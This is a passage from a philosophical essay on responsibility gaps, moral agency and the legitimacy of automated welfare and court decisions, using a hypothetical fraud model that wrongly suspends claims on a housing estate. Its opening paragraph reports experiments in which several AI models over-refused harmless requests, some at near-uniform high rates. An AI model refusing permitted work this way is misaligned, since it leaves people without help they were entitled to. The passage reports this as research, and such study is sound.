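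Both documents describe what a developer hopes for, so experiments are needed to find out how the models actually behave. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would harm nobody, and also tested cases in which refusing was clearly right. The GPT models refused at almost the same high rate in both. Grok helped with the harmless requests, but also with many that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two kinds of case better, though they also refused too often. The tests predate OpenAI's revision, so they don't show how the newer models behave. They do show that a model can follow rules faithfully without detecting when a rule no longer serves its purpose, which is when a claimant most needs an official to notice.

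Another of Lazar's experiments tested whether models' values are coherent. He and his colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the last, such as saving more and more lives. The models put the statements in the right order about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared every rung with unrelated statements. If a model's values are coherent, a higher rung should win these comparisons more often than a lower one. This held only 70% to 80% of the time for the best models, and 10% for a model without the later training. Models seemed more coherent on subjects close to their training, and Lazar suspects that the character developers instil may fade outside it. He has not yet tested this, but if he is right, character is least dependable in unforeseen situations, which are the ones developers want it for.

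### What good scores would say about agency

If a future model passed every one of these tests, it would be getting moral questions right because of the relevant facts. That would be good evidence of reasons-responsiveness, one of the capacities Semler requires of a moral agent. It would not persuade Véliz, who thinks that nothing can matter to a being without feelings. An ethics professor is no more responsible for her actions than a student who barely passes her course, so passing the tests also would not show that the model has duties or deserves blame.

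Bad scores on tests of moral reasoning can't show that a system is not an agent, because people make similar errors and we still hold them responsible for what they do. People have omission bias, and survey researchers have known for decades that the wording of a question changes people's answers.

Nearly all these tests also ask a model what someone ought to do. Lazar distinguishes knowing which action the reasons support from being disposed to take it, and says his group has mostly measured the first. An AI agent in a welfare office might explain well why a frightened claimant should be paid, then close her case because it was instructed to clear the backlog by Friday. Testing whether it would do this requires observing how it handles cases.

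## Who is responsible when a learning system does harm?

Suppose the hypothetical office whose model flags 650 claims suspends payment on each one until an investigator checks it. The office knows from its tests that about 490 of these claims are correct, so hundreds of people wait weeks for money they are owed. The model also retrains every night, and it has recently learned from a real fraud ring that claims sharing a moving date are suspicious. When the city council merges two address registers, it accidentally gives everyone on one housing estate the same moving date. The model then flags every claim from the estate, although the engineers had tested it in all the usual ways. With her payment suspended, one woman cannot pay her rent and loses her flat.

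A company built the model, an analyst chose the threshold, a director approved the suspensions, and a caseworker signed the letter. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them is to blame in cases like that of the estate, and how much it matters if nobody is.

### Matthias's argument

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who begins with things that do not learn. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, written or not, tell the user what a device will do and so give him control over it. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

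1. We can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently in the light of them.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules in response to surroundings that its maker cannot foresee.
4. So there are cases in which neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted or prevented what it did.
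5. So in those cases we cannot fairly blame anyone.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a more careful programmer could not have removed them all. Matthias thinks that it is unrealistic to give up such machines, and that we will have to find a way to deal with the gap in moral and legal responsibility.

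The argument is fairly persuasive about the housing estate, but much less so about the 490 correct claims. The director did not know which of the flagged claimants were innocent, but she knew that about three quarters of them would be. Matthias says that such statistics are no use for assigning responsibility, because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. However, we can blame people for imposing a risk even if they do not know who will be harmed, as when someone throws bricks off a roof into a crowd.

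Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits, because society has decided to use a risky technology. But some people made that decision, and a patient can ask them to defend it.

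The third premise also does not apply to many systems. If a model stays fixed between updates, an office can test the exact version it will use. Matthias would reply that testing a neural network only shows how it behaves on the cases tested. That is true, so there may be some responsibility gap even for a fixed model, though a smaller one.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the dock:

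- **The programmer.** She may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that she neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming her to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** His orders influence a truly autonomous weapon, but they do not determine what it does. The more it chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him for its choices.
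- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it. We could dock its wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that we would regret on finding it innocent. If a machine could suffer like that, we would have to mourn it like a soldier, and sending it to war would no longer spare us any deaths that matter.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them, but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the death happened. He therefore concludes that using such weapons at all would be wrong, whereas Matthias takes the use of learning machines for granted.

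Something like Sparrow's requirement about killing seems right for a welfare office too. If the state takes away a woman's income, it owes her someone who will answer for it. But Sparrow would probably not find a responsibility gap in the housing estate case, because he distinguishes being autonomous from being unpredictable. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for them wherever they land. A fraud model has no purposes of its own, so it is much more like a shell than a child soldier. On this view, the director is responsible for what happened on the estate, although nobody could have predicted it.

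### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that at least three other kinds of responsibility can also be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame | Nobody could have foreseen what happened to the estate |
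| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to each other | The caseworker cannot tell the woman why her payment stopped |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | The director cannot tell parliament how the model works, because the company keeps it secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The engineers think only about accuracy |

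The public accountability gap matters most for government. Caseworkers who met claimants in person used to have considerable discretion to judge cases that the rules did not settle. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues on how digital systems have moved much of this discretion to the people who translate legislation into software and to the analysts who handle the data. These people rarely have to explain themselves in public, and many work for private companies that are not politically accountable. Virginia Eubanks, for example, describes contractors for some American states that could not or would not explain failures in their systems for allocating welfare benefits. Agencies also exchange so much data that a citizen with a wrong record may not be able to find out which agency to ask.

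If a private company cannot explain a decision, its customers can sometimes go elsewhere. A claimant at a public office usually can't, and an official who cannot explain a decision also breaks the chain of accountability to voters. An ordinary program with secret rules can break that chain too, even if it doesn't learn. The chain can also break when somebody is clearly to blame. A court might convict an engineer of negligence while parliament still did not know how the office chose whom to investigate.

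Making the model easier to explain would help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. An expert may be able to work out afterwards what happened on the estate even though nobody could have predicted it. And if a manager releases a system knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, we can blame her for that decision without understanding the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to ensure that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person understands the system's limits and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for the action.

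Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, thinks it is confusing to call all four problems responsibility gaps. He reserves the term for a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much our best theories allow us to assign. We have good reason to keep the four problems apart, whatever we call them, because a good explanation might satisfy parliament without making it fair to blame anyone.

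### Is this just the problem of many hands?

Large organisations made it hard to tell who was responsible for harm long before they used learning systems. In 1980 Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. Da Silva retells the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found that the company's checks and management were extremely sloppy, but the courts could not find any individual seriously enough at fault.

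Another of Pettit's examples, about a pay cut, shows that three people are enough. The same thing could happen on a committee deciding whether to buy the fraud model. Suppose the committee will buy it only if a majority finds it accurate, a majority finds it fair, and a majority finds its decisions easy to appeal.

| | Accurate? | Fair? | Easy to appeal? | Would buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
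| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The committee buys the model, though every member thinks it should not. Each can point to a vote against it. They are not blameless, since they agreed to the procedure and could have stopped when they saw the result. But because none of them judged the model good enough, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for that judgment.

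Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that gaps in culpability existed before learning machines. They think AI makes these gaps worse by involving more people and making the outcome harder for any of them to foresee. This seems right in the case of the estate, where a clerk's merger and a pattern in the model together produced a result that neither would have produced alone.

Others agree that such responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and we accept this. They think we should accept it with AI too, if its makers have kept the risk of failure as low as technology allows and protected each person from harm as far as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable care for such systems. Engineers may honestly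 believe they did all that anyone could expect, while the public disagrees. Courts have faced a similar problem with medical negligence, and some no longer leave the standard of care entirely to doctors.

### Tigard's denial

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as two possibilities. If we can trace what a machine did to human beings, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is responsible and it is a mistake to demand that somebody be. Peter Königs also calls gaps a mirage, but because he attributes the harm to the recklessness or malice of developers and users.

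Tigard is surely right that we sometimes want a culprit when there isn't one. When a storm destroys a house and everybody took reasonable precautions, the owner may long to blame someone, but there is no responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich has proposed a test that distinguishes storms from gaps. There is a gap when something that is only minimally an agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A storm is not even minimally an agent. It is debatable whether a fraud model is, but it clearly does work that a person used to do, and a caseworker who suspended a whole estate because of one suspicious date would have had to answer for it.

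So the woman's demand is reasonable even if nobody is to blame, because the office chose to replace a person who would have had to answer her. Tigard also thinks that responsibility is not only about blame. *Find the Gap* (2024) quotes him as writing that in holding others to account, "we want to see that the future is better than the past." The paper argues on similar grounds that the people who design and use such systems should become more answerable to those they affect, which does not require proof that they did anything wrong.

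### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. By "responsible" he means answerable. He proposes that someone is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Kiener takes his main example from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through sheer bad luck, runs over a child. He has done nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to ask the driver what happened and whether he took care, and that the driver has a duty to reply, even if all he can say is that he did his best and it was not enough.

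Kiener explains why by drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who promised his children a day at the beach and could not take them still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe. Now that a child is dead, the next best thing includes answering to the parents, because refusing would add disrespect to their loss.

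Kiener then applies this to machines. Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, buys fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash. Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan are answerable for it, and that Carol is no less responsible because Dan is responsible too. How much each contributed may affect how strong the duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first. But someone whose defective backup system never came into operation would not be answerable for the crash, because she did not cause it.

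The company, the analyst, the director, the caseworker and the clerk who merged the registers may all be answerable for what happened on the housing estate. Kiener recognises that this causes a new problem. The woman can't practically question all of them, and it would be arbitrary and unfair to pick one.

Kiener's solution is that someone can take responsibility by declaring herself responsible, a view David Enoch has also defended. One objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener replies that the director was already answerable, and that by declaring herself responsible she permits others to single her out. But this works only for answerability. Da Silva reports Kiener's argument that a commander who accepts blame in advance for a robot's actions doesn't change whether he is blameworthy. If he is at fault, he is blameworthy anyway, and if he isn't,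 his promise can't make blame appropriate. A director who says "I take full responsibility" can therefore commit herself to explaining what happened, but she can't change whether she or anyone else is guilty.

It is less clear that the lorry driver is responsible for the accident. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his. Perhaps the accident only gives the driver a new duty to be decent to the parents. Kiener says that even if strict answerability is not real responsibility, a good system of it might be all we need. I doubt that the woman would agree if all five people told her, truthfully, that they had done their best. The claimants among the 490 are better placed, because the director made a judgement about them and can try to defend it.

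Kiener's worry about singling people out also seems less serious in government. Part of a director's job is to answer for her office, so a claimant who starts with her is not choosing at random.

### Danaher's defence of some gaps

Danaher thinks we should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and whatever we choose leaves something wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the other. Danaher says we can cope by persuading ourselves that the choice was not really tragic, getting someone else to make it, or making it ourselves and living with it. Each has drawbacks, and getting someone else to choose usually moves the burden to them. A machine that feels nothing would not suffer from that burden, so it may sometimes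 be worth delegating the choice to a machine and accepting that nobody is responsible for the result.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, discusses his article's example of content moderators, whose work spares other people from seeing traumatic material but often harms the moderators' own mental health. If software did the work equally well, there would be a good case for using it.

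A welfare office may also face tragic choices, for instance when it has one emergency flat and two homeless families. Letting software decide might relieve the official, but the family that lost would still want to know why, and Danaher's argument doesn't give them much of an answer. Nor does it excuse the office for suspending payments on the housing estate, which was a mistake, not a tragic choice. The threshold is a harder case because any setting harms somebody. But the analyst chose it in advance for every claimant, so leaving the responsibility gap open would hide a human decision. Danaher concedes that some autonomous systems make the burden of choice heavier, and he claims only that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome.

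### Could the system answer for itself?

If no human is responsible for what happened on the estate, perhaps the system is. Christian List, who has written with Pettit about the agency of groups, compares AI systems to corporations. Pettit thinks a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and can control what it does. The ferry company arguably met these conditions, since it could have noticed that its checks were poor and improved them, even if no single employee could. Pettit thinks corporate responsibility is the only way to avoid such gaps in responsibility.

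According to Danaher and Da Silva, List suggested in 2021 that some AI systems could be responsible in much the same way. For systems that don't meet the conditions, his second-best solution is to require someone to accept liability for the harm they do, without proof of fault.

The obvious objection is that corporations, unlike AI systems, contain people. Coeckelbergh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that even when an organisation is a legal person, we can trace its responsibility to human beings. A company also has money to compensate its victims, but Da Silva notes that an AI system cannot do so if it cannot hold funds.

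List has a partial answer. The committee that bought the fraud model reached a conclusion that none of its members held, so we can't trace that judgement to any of them in a simple way. If the committee is responsible for it, then something can be responsible without having a mind like ours. But the committee can respond to the reasons given by the woman from the estate because its members can listen to her, feel ashamed and vote again. The comparison with corporations therefore doesn't show that a system without such members could be responsible. We would need evidence that the system itself can respond to reasons and stand by its answers.

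Two other works consider whether machines could bear some lesser form of responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that they can be blameworthy in a sense connected with attributability, meaning that an action reveals what its agent is like. If that paper is right, we might reasonably think worse of a system that treated people callously, but this would not give the woman an explanation. *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026) asks whether robots could give one, and holds that an answer requires, among other things, sincerity and an orientation toward moral standards. A language model could easily write the woman an apology, but it is much harder to say what would make it sincere, particularly since models' general descriptions of their own conduct have proved so unreliable.

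List's comparison may be more useful for deciding whether a welfare office can be responsible. The office is already a group that can weigh evidence and change its policies, and the model is one of its tools. If groups can be responsible, the office can be responsible for the estate, whether or not the model is an agent.

### Where the verdicts differ

The views agree more about the 490 correct claims than about the housing estate. Few of the sources discuss welfare offices, so the table applies their principles to both cases.

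| View | The 490 correct claims | The housing estate |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody for each error, though the decision to use the model is open to criticism | Nobody |
| Sparrow | The director | The director, because the model is unpredictable but has no purposes of its own |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | The director is to blame if she had no good reason for the policy | Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the office still owes the public an explanation |
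| Tigard | Whichever people we can trace the policy to | The same, and if there are none, nothing is missing |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed is answerable, and some may also be to blame | Everyone who contributed is answerable |
| Danaher | A gap might be tolerable only if the choice of threshold was truly tragic | No reason to welcome a gap |
| List | The office, and perhaps the director too | The office, or someone who accepted liability in advance |

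Most of the disagreement about the estate comes from using "responsible" in different senses. Matthias could agree with Kiener that the director should explain what happened, as long as nobody blames her for it. The dispute between Matthias and Sparrow is harder to settle by clarifying the word, because they disagree about whether choosing to use an unpredictable system makes someone responsible for whatever it does. I think Sparrow is closer to the truth when the system has power over people who cannot avoid it. The director couldn't have predicted this particular accident, but she could have predicted that some would happen, and she let the model stop people's income before anybody had looked at their files.

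### Whom people actually blame

Experiments suggest that using an algorithm can reduce the blame an organisation receives, whether or not it should. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think of the algorithm as prejudiced. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

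In a laboratory experiment described in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people could avoid punishment more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than by delegating it to another person. This gives managers a motive to automate the decisions most likely to hurt someone.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, found that people were more likely to blame an AI system for a wrong if they thought it had a mind. If a welfare office replaces a bare score with a polite assistant that writes "I have reviewed your claim", claimants may therefore direct some of their anger at the assistant.

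Sharing control with a machine does not always protect a person from blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), asked people about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed whichever had made it more. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. A caseworker who approves an algorithm's bad recommendation may be in a similar position to the driver.

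These experiments mostly used invented cases, and a real claimant who has lost her flat may be less forgiving than a volunteer reading about such a claimant. But if the results carry over, the director and the company have the most to gain from saying that "the system" made a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to take care. The director could have ordered a check of each file before suspending any payments, and she is less likely to pay for such checks next time if the public blames the model.

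## Why does a democracy need decisions that someone can answer for?

The woman from the housing estate can complain that the model was wrong about her. If the office replaced it with a model that made fewer mistakes than any caseworker, hardly anyone would be harmed, so there would be little to blame anyone for. Some political philosophers think that claimants, and citizens in general, could still demand to know what gives the office the right to decide cases this way.

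### Deciding well and having the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, call power legitimate when it meets the conditions that make it morally permissible among free and equal people. They criticize research on automated decisions for mostly neglecting legitimacy and asking only whether the decisions are fair.

In their main example, you are an excellent investor, and your friend spends impulsively and buys risky shares. You would manage her money better than she does, but that does not entitle you to manage it. They borrow Seth Lazar's distinction between who exercises power, how they exercise it, and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone decides, and expertise mostly helps people decide well and for good ends. None of these determines who may decide. Good ends can still matter a great deal. For example,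 the government of apartheid South Africa was illegitimate, but it was right to enforce its law against murder.

The example of the friend is an imperfect comparison, because nobody else has to make decisions about her money, whereas somebody has to decide which benefit claims to pay. Skill is surely a good reason to prefer one official to another, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide. A brilliant lawyer who walked into a courtroom and began sentencing people would have no right to do so, however fair the sentences were.

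Public acceptance does not prove that an institution is legitimate either. Many social scientists follow Max Weber and call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. But people can be wrong about this, as they were about Enron and Volkswagen before their scandals came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think mistakes are especially likely with automated decisions, because people stop questioning systems they use every day, software seems objective, and its owners often keep it secret. A survey showing that most claimants trust the fraud model would be useful to the office, but it would not show that the office has a right to use it.

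Stone and Mittelstadt consider three things that might make power legitimate. The first is consent, which requires information and a reasonable alternative. A welfare claimant cannot take her claim to a different office, and poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so consent works, at best, only when little is at stake. Another comes from John Rawls, who held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Reasonable people disagree about how many innocent people an office may investigate to catch one wrong claim, so Rawls's test will not settle that question, though it may settle whether everyone should have a vote.

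Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and within what limits. Citizens need not make the technical decisions. Parliaments, for example, license insurance companies and forbid them to discriminate, but let them set the premiums. No real democracy gives everyone equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt accept that legitimacy is a matter of degree.

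An office that already has the right to decide claims does not need fresh permission for every new tool, but it does need authorisation for new power, such as the influence that the maker of COMPAS gained over whom courts detain before trial. Some of this power looks technical, so a parliament may delegate it without noticing. If it approves "a risk model" and leaves the threshold to the company, it has delegated one of the system's most important value judgements.

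### From power to a duty to explain

Authorising someone to use power achieves little if nobody can find out how she uses it. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, builds an argument on this:

1. Computational systems give the people who control them new or greater power over others.
2. Unless something extremely important is at stake, such power is permissible only if they exercise it by proper procedures and have the right to exercise it.
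3. They meet these two standards only if members of the political community can tell that they do.
4. People can tell only if those in power can explain how they reach decisions, and who reaches them.
5. So those in power owe the community explanations.

Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Proper procedures limit that power, apply clear public rules consistently, and let people challenge decisions and replace the decision-makers. The right to exercise it comes from the people subject to it, who typically authorise it through democratic processes.

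The argument depends mostly on its third step, the publicity requirement. Voters clearly cannot punish officials for breaking rules if they cannot tell whether anyone broke them. Lazar also makes the bolder claim that an office that secretly treated everyone as equals would still not give them equal standing, because people's social relations depend partly on how they understand them.

Lazar makes a similar point about authority. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people it has picked, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. She is a constable but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority over you and failed.

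This is convincing, but a badge would solve the problem without showing how a constable decides whom to fine. Lazar addresses that with the example of someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a community governs itself less if its officials act in its name for reasons it cannot discover. The comparison is weaker if the community has tested the system carefully and has good grounds to rely on it, as patients often rely on drugs they do not understand. Even then, the simpler point about punishing officials holds.

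Lazar thinks these explanations are owed mainly to the political community, not only to the person whose case it is. The office has to be able to explain itself when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it doesn't have to send everyone a personal account of the model. It may often explain the system as a whole instead of a single decision.

### What the office would have to explain

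Lazar lists several things that citizens need to check. The examples in the table apply his list to the welfare office.

| What citizens need to check | What the office might have to show |
|---|---|
| The rules | Which legal rules the system applies, and whether anyone changed them to suit the software |
| The evidence | What data the model learned from, and whether an office should use such data at all |
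| Equal treatment | Whether the score changes when only an irrelevant feature, such as race, does |
| Robustness | Whether a trivial change in the file, or an equally good model, would have reversed the result |
| The reasons | Whether the model relies on a mere correlation where the law requires a cause |
| Responsibility | What the engineers, the analyst and the director each contributed |
| Authority | A record that links the decision to someone whom the public authorised to make it |

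Engineers can answer some of these questions by running the model on altered files, and the answers to others are in laws, contracts and minutes. Nobody has to follow a calculation through millions of parameters. Lazar thinks such explanations are already technically possible. People can give them too, since a caseworker can report what evidence she used without analysing her private motives, so his argument does not depend on people being less opaque than machines.

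Showing afterwards that a decision was justified is not enough, because it does not explain how the office reached the decision. Explanations may matter most when a decision was unjustified. Lazar mentions Robodebt, the Australian debt-collection scheme, where an explanation revealed that the software was applying a rule it should not have been applying.

A common objection is that most of us would prefer an effective treatment that doctors can't explain to a less effective one that they can. Lazar replies that medicine has randomised trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. All three may be missing when an office uses a model to detect fraud. The office learns the truth only about the files it opens, and it may be under pressure to save money at the claimant's expense.

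Another objection is that cheats will exploit any explanation they get. Lazar suggests explaining the system to the public's representatives in private, as an army might explain its use of AI to a committee of parliament. That is sensible, but it weakens the publicity requirement, because ordinary citizens could no longer check for themselves and would have to trust their representatives.

Companies often need to meet only some of these demands, because an ordinary business only has the public's permission to operate, while a welfare office acts in the public's name. But Lazar thinks mostly the same standards apply when companies take over governing, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law.

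Some explanations can increase an office's power over people. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for someone to get a better result. A child-protection system might tell parents they can get their child back if they move house or stop drinking. The parents then know how to get what they want, but they cannot tell whether the advice makes sense and can hardly refuse it. Publishing every technical detail, on the other hand, mostly empowers the experts who can read it. Pamuk would rather have officials justify how the whole system distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people have settled politically. In the office whose model flagged 650 claims, the director would have to defend investigating 490 correct claims to find 160 wrong ones.

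Other philosophers doubt that explanations deserve so much attention. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* holds that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes. These objections are stronger against a personal right to have every decision explained than against Lazar's more limited demand. Judging systems by their outcomes also would not show who had the right to pursue those outcomes.

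### Reasons about one person

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari emphasize the reasons for each decision. They start from Thomas Christiano's view that people need to be able to see that the state treats them as equals. Officials get their authority from carrying out what the legislature has decided. Citizens can check that officials are doing this only if each decision rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and the people concerned have access to those reasons.

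They argue that machine learning tends to fail on both counts, because it is usually opaque and classifies people by their similarity to others. The police may fine a motorist because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and people who drive sports cars often speed. A welfare office does much the same as fining her for her car if it stops someone's payment because claimants who frequently move tend to make wrong claims. The office is less clearly wrong if it uses the pattern only to choose which files to open, since it has not yet decided anything against anyone.

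The argument also needs some adjustment for language models. A refusal letter drafted by a model can cite the right section of the law and the right facts from the claimant's file, so the stated reasons need not be statistical. But nobody can tell from reading the letter whether those reasons produced the recommendation.

Beckman and his colleagues accept that public bodies can use machine learning in some cases. Some steps never came with reasons. Nobody asks a police officer to explain how she matched a driver's face to the photograph on a licence, so little is lost if a camera does it. In other cases, they think it is enough for the institutions around the system to give public reasons. The decision to introduce the system must be open and reasoned, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use it.

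A claimant may also feel that nobody has really thought about her. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both what decision-makers know or believe and what they do. A caseworker who stops a payment only because a light has turned red, without learning anything about the claimant, seems to fail in both respects. This complaint is the claimant's own, so even an excellent report to parliament about the model's error rates would not answer it.

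### What a litigant gets from a judge

The case for caring only about results is perhaps strongest in the courts. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would in principle let software replace judges if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human opinions do. Cass Sunstein points out that human judges are inconsistent. In one study of the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although cases were assigned at random. An algorithm, he says, would give the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday. That is true of a fixed model, but not always of one that is retrained or that samples its answers.

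Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, accepts that consistency matters. The rule of law requires officials to apply the law they have announced, so that people can consider it when deciding what to do. But he thinks the main reason for this requirement is respect for people's rational autonomy, their ability to weigh reasons and act on their own judgement. If so, how a court reaches its decision matters as well as what it decides.

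Tasioulas takes an example from Plato, in which a doctor who treats slaves prescribes from trial and error and explains nothing, while a doctor who treats free citizens talks to the patient, learns from him, and persuades him before starting treatment. Both might prescribe the same medicine. Tasioulas thinks machine learning resembles the first doctor, and that replacing judges with it would sacrifice three things.

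- **Explainability.** A court should justify its decision by the law, and that justification should be what produced the decision. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. Lex Machina, a program that predicts the results of American patent cases, uses such data as the names of the judges and law firms. It may predict very well, but it does not apply patent law.
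- **Answerability.** A judge commits herself to the law and to the claim that it requires this verdict in this case. Someone who loses may disagree strongly and still value having a judge who stands behind the decision. The designers of a system are responsible for designing it, but none of them has decided this case.
- **Reciprocity.** The judge and the parties are all trying to work out what the same law requires of them. At a trial, the parties can argue their case and the judge can show that she has listened.

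The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge even if a human would make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they have noticed something valuable, though he leaves open how valuable it is. An asylum seeker whose case goes to the judge who admits 5% of applicants has a human who can answer for the decision, but would probably much prefer a consistent program.

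Tasioulas also concedes that judges sometimes rationalise and can be hard to hold to account in practice. He replies that human judging at least makes it possible to do better. That possibility is reasonable to value in an appeal court with time to hear arguments, but it is not much comfort to a claimant whose caseworker has five minutes for each file. Tasioulas would decide each proposal to replace a judge with software on its merits, rather than rule them all out.

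### Freedom from officials

Human judgement can also be something to fear. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automating how officials apply the law can make people freer and more equal. They start from Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which is being subject to an agent's uncontrolled power to interfere with one's choices. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes with her is still unfree, because she depends on his will.

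Laws reduce domination by limiting what officials can do, but somebody has to interpret them. Police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" have much freedom in choosing whom to search, and Sparks and Jayaram think this leaves the rest of us partly at their mercy. Software has no will of its own, so a claimant doesn't have to flatter it or worry about its mood. Niko Kolodny similarly argues that obeying old laws does not make us anyone's inferiors, because the people who wrote them are dead.

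The obvious objection is that software can transmit the will of whoever controls it. Sparks and Jayaram agree that this happens when a bank designs a lending algorithm for its own benefit. They think a public system avoids the problem if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors everyone can accept. Even without these conditions, a general choice made in advance may be better than an official's choice about the person in front of him.

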